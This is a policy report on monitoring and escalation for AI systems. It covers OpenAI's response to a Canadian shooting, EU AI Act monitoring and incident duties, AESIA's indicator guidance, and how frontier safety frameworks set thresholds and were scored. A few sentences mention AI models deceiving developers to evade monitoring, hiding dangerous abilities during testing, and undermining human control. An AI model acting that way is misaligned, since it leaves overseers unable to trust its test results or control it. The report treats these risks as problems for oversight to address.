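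A low threshold could even make some attacks harder to prevent. If people with violent thoughts expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop mentioning those thoughts, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to steer them towards help. None of these writers offers evidence of how many people would do this. OpenAI could look for signs of it, for instance by checking whether explicit threats became less common after news coverage of an arrest, though a drop could also mean the coverage had deterred people from making threats.

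Geist and Giansante could both accept government requirements, but they differ on timing. Geist first wants companies to disclose their full escalation standards and publish yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. If those standards prove too strict, he would have governments develop uniform requirements that balance safety and privacy. Giansante wants enforceable requirements now. The argument for disclosure first is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people would be reported to the police under a given threshold, so a legislature that set one today would be guessing. But OpenAI has disclosed very little voluntarily, and a law may be needed to get even the basic numbers.

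A law could start with the requirements that depend least on the exact threshold for referral. It could require a provider to have a written standard, a time limit for urgent cases, a named person who decides, and a record of every case in which that person rejects a recommendation to refer. It could also protect companies that report in good faith and penalise only those that ignore their own procedures. An independent body could then review a sample of decisions, both to refer and not to refer, before anyone set a national threshold.

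### Canada's response

Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI representatives on 24 February 2026 and said afterwards they were disappointed. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds OpenAI's automated systems use for violence.

After a call with Altman in early March, Solomon announced further commitments. OpenAI would consider how to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement in high-risk cases. It would also report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users and repeat offenders, and Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine that report.

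According to Solomon, Altman also agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and to report any that qualified to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. This may be the most valuable of the commitments, because the review could identify people the old criteria missed and show how many more referrals the new ones produce. But BetaKit reports that OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this commitment.

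Solomon said in February that the government was preparing several bills that touched on AI safety, including an update to the privacy law. British Columbia's attorney general has since proposed changes to the Criminal Code that would make people accountable for what AI systems do.

The province's privacy commissioner is separately trying to obtain the evidence. In February, the office asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of its chatbot's exchanges with the attacker. When the company did not comply, the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could have influenced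 the user's behaviour, so it may reveal more about the conversations than about the decision not to call the police.

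## EU monitoring duties and developers' safety frameworks: what written rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep monitoring "high-risk" AI systems after selling them (Article 72) and to report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). The high-risk category, which has the Act's most detailed rules, includes systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

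### Who has to monitor and report

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, such as a hospital or employer, which uses it. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. Like the US guidance for banks, the article prescribes no statistic or threshold.

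Deployers have less to do. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), explains in a guide for companies that deployers must tell the provider about incidents and unusual behaviour. If they cannot reach the provider, they must make any necessary changes themselves and stop using the system.

This arrangement is weak because deployers often hold the evidence of harm. A hospital learns within days which patients had sepsis, but the company that sold the prediction model doesn't, unless the hospital shares its records. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide. A hospital that reports only unusual behaviour would have nothing to report about a model that has missed two-thirds of cases since it was installed. Providers could avoid this problem by requiring buyers to share outcome data regularly as a condition of sale.

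A serious incident under Article 73 is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give the deadlines for reporting one, along with those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models:

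| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. It would not cover the roughly 1,000 sepsis cases at Michigan that Epic's model missed but clinicians treated in time. SB 53 also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt.

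Gradual harms fit both definitions poorly. A suicide after months of chatbot conversations could be a serious incident if the chatbot contributed to it. But if thousands of users slowly withdraw from their friends, there may be no single event to report. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open question when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many.

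Articles 72 and 73 probably don't cover most ordinary chatbot use, because general conversation is not among the high-risk uses. Separate rules apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission published a template for their incident reports in November 2025. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

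### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the AI Omnibus. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

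Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Read literally, they have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. They probably have little practical effect yet, because the monitoring is meant to check requirements that are not in force. The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, supports this reading. It sets 2 August 2028 as the latest start date for equivalent monitoring duties for AI in machinery, to align them with the other high-risk rules.

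A system is also exempt if its provider sells the first unit before the relevant date and does not later change the design significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and never redesigned might therefore never come under Article 72. Tools built on language models change more often, so they may lose the exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

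The Omnibus also made the monitoring plan more flexible. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply, to publish guidance with a voluntary template. Providers can fit their plans to their products, but outsiders will find the plans harder to compare. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting, but it had still not issued the final version in the summer of 2026.

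### Turning the duty into indicators

AESIA's guide is not legally binding, but it shows what a monitoring plan might contain. It defines an indicator as a piece of data with a scale of acceptable values and an explanation of what a value outside the scale would mean. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL becomes an indicator when the company adds an acceptable range, here 70 to 99, and decides that a higher reading calls for a closer look at the patient. That range is a poor choice for an insulin pump, because 115 is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes and the pump would raise alerts for much of the day.

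The guide's annexes list 27 indicators with example ranges. They don't assign a response to each one, but the guide's worked examples describe some responses:

| Indicator | Source of the data | Example range | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions per minute by an insulin pump | The pump's log files | 90 to 180 | Supervisors get an email or text message, check the logs and arrange an inspection of the pump |
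| Recall, or sensitivity | Periodic comparison of predictions with outcomes | 80% to 100% | None given |
| Change in the inputs | Logged inputs | An average of 1 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) | In a staff promotion system, the team gets an email, investigates possible bias and corrects the system |

The number of predictions is the easiest of these to monitor, since a computer can count them without human judgement. In one of the guide's examples, a pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640, which is clearly a fault. But the normal rate of 45 is below the range of 90 to 180 that the guide gives elsewhere for the same pump. The figures are only illustrations, but a company whose pump ran at 45 would get constant alerts if it copied that range without checking its own data.

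Measuring sensitivity requires knowing what happened later, and a company may never know whether an employee whom the system rejected for promotion would have done well. AESIA suggests having the personnel department assess a control sample of employees by hand and comparing the results with the system's. This is a good use of human judgement, but it shows only where people and the system differ, and the people may be wrong.

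The annexes also include the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, with an example range of 0.7 to 1. The results for Epic's sepsis model give an F1 score of about 0.18 for the original version at Michigan and about 0.19 for the revised version at Mass General Brigham. A hospital that applied the example range literally would have to switch off both versions, even though alerts from the original sped up treatment in the Cleveland trial.

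The range for text inputs is too wide to be useful. In the guide's example, inputs average 6.8 tokens with a standard deviation of 2.1. The average could rise tenfold to 68 tokens, 29 standard deviations above the old average, without triggering an alert. A population stability index would detect that change at once.

AESIA also recommends keeping a history of results, to catch trends before results cross a threshold. In its example, accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, and the minimum is 98%. The second drop is twice the first, and if the drops kept doubling, accuracy would fall below the minimum two tests later.

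None of the 27 indicators measures what a system tells people, so none covers flattery, emotional dependence, manipulation or veiled threats. None compares outcomes between ethnic groups either, although the promotion example is about discrimination. In that example, the team finds the bias because a shift in the ethnic mix of employees triggers an alert. The same bias would have triggered no alert if the mix had stayed constant.

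The indicators closest to dependence measure usage. The example range for interactions is up to 1,000 per user per day, so someone who sent a companion chatbot 900 messages a day would look normal. The example range for average session length is 5 to 60 minutes. A company that applied this range to each user might flag some people who are becoming dependent, along with many who use the system for work.

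AESIA presents most of its annexes as a minimum that companies should extend after assessing their own risks. It also accepts that an indicator may be only a reason to investigate. For instance, if a user has logged in from 15 different places, staff may need to check where those logins came from. A chatbot company could likewise treat long sessions as a reason to review a sample of conversations, not as a measurement of dependence.

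Australia's standard for government AI says less about what to measure and more about alerts. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies should define severity levels, such as major, minor and warning, and the thresholds or unusual patterns that trigger each one. They should also decide who receives each alert and how, for example by text message or email. Agencies choose the threshold values themselves. The alert criterion doesn't mention how quickly the recipient must respond or what that person may do. Practitioners told NIST that these parts of an escalation path were often unclear.

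### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Developers of the most advanced, or frontier, models also write rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires a framework.

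*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each framework pair key risk indicators with key control indicators, as Campos and colleagues had proposed. If a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach a set level. If it can't, the developer should pause development or hold back the model until it can.

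An invented example shows where the two levels might come from. Suppose a developer expects $N$ people a year to try to use its model for a serious cyberattack. A share $s$ of the attempts that get past the safeguards would succeed, and the developer will accept at most $T$ successful attacks a year. If the safeguards block a share $c$ of attempts, the developer needs

$$N \times s \times (1-c) \le T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge 1 - \frac{T}{N s}$$

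With 1,000 attempts a year and at most one successful attack, the required level rises quickly with the model's skill:

| Model's score on a hacking test | Share of unblocked attempts that succeed | Share of attempts the safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 45% | 1% | 90% |
| 60% | 5% | 98% |

Under the developer's rule for the last row, a model that scores 60% would need safeguards that block at least 98% of attempts. If they blocked only 95%, the developer would expect 2.5 successful attacks a year and would have to hold the model back.

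The control indicator needs its own evidence. To be 95% confident that the safeguards block at least 98% of attempts, testers would have to make 149 representative attempts and have all of them blocked. It also matters whether the 98% refers to tries or attackers. If each attacker tries five times and the safeguards block 98% of tries independently, about 10% of attackers will get through at least once. To block 98% of attackers, the safeguards would have to block 99.6% of tries.

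The least reliable numbers are those the developer has to guess, such as how many people will attempt an attack. If 3,000 people tried instead of 1,000, the same safeguards would allow three successful attacks a year instead of one. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend safety margins and a risk model that justifies each pair of thresholds.

The same structure could apply to data from deployed systems. For example, a chatbot company could decide that if more than 0.1% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, at least 95% of planted test cases must reach a human reviewer within an hour. This rule can work without agreement on exactly how much harm the chatbot causes, but people still have to agree on what counts as a sign.

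### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would have reached 54%.

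| Part of the framework | Median | Best score on each criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds for indicators fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where even the companies' best practices combined were poor. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

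These scores measure what companies had written by 2025, not how well they controlled risks, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly. Scoring also involved judgement. The benchmark came from a paper by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the scoring paper, so a low score partly means that a company had not adopted the approach they favour. Readers can partly make up for these limitations by using the published quotations and reasoning to check individual scores.

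The low governance scores are the simplest to fix. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Companies in other industries have had both for decades. Europe's Code of Practice now requires its signatories to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist. Naming the people who hold these responsibilities would help establish who can act on an alert, provided they can also overrule a product team.

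### Tests before release and data from live use

Most of the risk indicators with explicit thresholds are benchmarks, which developers run before release and sometimes repeat later. Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the public frameworks of eleven developers for what they monitor after release. Measures based on these practices could serve as indicators as follows:

| Measure | When developers can collect it | What it indicates |
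|---|---|---|
| Score on tests of dangerous abilities | Before release, sometimes again later | Risk |
| Share of testers' attacks that get past the safeguards | Mostly before release | Control |
| Share of users' requests or the model's replies that classifiers flag | Live use | Risk |
| Weaknesses that outsiders report for a reward | Live use | Control |
| Average time before staff detect an incident | Live use | Control |

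Eight of the eleven frameworks clearly describe rewards for reporting weaknesses, seven describe monitoring of users and six describe monitoring of outputs. Sidhu and colleagues' summaries of these policies give no figure from live use that would trigger a particular action. For example, xAI's framework mentions alerts when measurements cross thresholds, but the summary gives no values. Companies may well have such values internally.

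Tests before release can also determine how closely a company monitors a model afterwards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, if tests show that a model's reasoning could help it undermine human control, the company may add automated monitoring of that reasoning. This is close to a paired rule, but the word "may" makes the monitoring optional.

Automated measures from live use are incomplete too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were problems in running the services, and the share may be quite different for harm to users. Because automated monitors can miss incidents, complaints need a route into the same escalation path.

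### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Numbers make a promise easier to check. If a company promises to hold back any model that scores 60% until its safeguards block 98% of attacks, an outsider who has both results can tell whether it kept the promise. An outsider can't do the same with a promise to take appropriate measures against severe risks. Numbers also make it obvious when a company loosens its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and noted that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from sensible adaptation.

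The argument against numerical thresholds is that the measurements may not be precise enough to justify them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and that there is little stable scientific consensus to replace them. A model's abilities also depend on its instructions and the tools it can use. Suppose a model scores 52% on a hacking test with basic tools and 68% with better ones. Whether it crosses a 60% threshold depends on which tools the developer chose, so the threshold means little unless the framework also specifies the test procedure.

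That choice lets developers game the tests, since a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to use the weaker tools. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might itself hide dangerous abilities during testing. AESIA warns of a milder version of the problem, in which people gradually choose inputs that suit the algorithm, so the metrics improve even though the system has not changed.

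SB 53 may also discourage precise promises. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to pause at 60% is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. If regulators want checkable commitments, they will probably have to require a minimum level of detail.

Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into those that lack scientific consensus, those where frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. These categories help decide where to require numbers. The missing risk officers and audits are in the last category, so companies can fix them without waiting for scientific agreement. There is no scientific consensus on how much flattery is acceptable, so a law that required a threshold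 today would mostly produce arbitrary figures.

A commitment can be checkable without putting a number on the harm. Stelling and colleagues accept qualitative thresholds if their conditions are measurable. A rule that delays an update when three of eight testers object is easy to verify, even though each objection is subjective. For emotional dependence, a company could promise to have people label 1,000 random conversations a month, publish how often they agree, and have a named executive decide within a week whether a rise in dependence requires action. Where measurement is weak, it seems better to start with rules like these and add numerical limits on the harm once reviewers agree well enough to support them.

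### Revising thresholds

Any threshold will need revision as models and users change. Sidhu and colleagues advise companies to balance false alarms against missed cases, review that balance periodically to prevent alert fatigue, and set targets for detection time that match the risk. They don't recommend an interval or a method, and their list of open problems includes how to calibrate monitors that must keep up with rapid change. Ziosi and colleagues leave monitoring and review out of their survey to keep its scope manageable.

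Some events should prompt a review before the scheduled date. AESIA gives the example of a company that merges with another and changes its promotion policy. The provider of its promotion software should then check whether the indicators still suit the new risks, whether other rules apply and who should receive the alerts. A new model, a new age group of users or a change in the monitor would be equally good reasons to review a chatbot early.

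Periodic reviews can also loosen a threshold gradually. If a company raises a 1% alert threshold by a fifth at each of four reviews, the threshold ends up at about 2.1%, although each change looks modest. Stelling and colleagues identify a similar risk across the industry, because several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could decline together. To make such changes visible, a company could publish the reason for each revision and the number of alerts the original threshold would have produced on current data.
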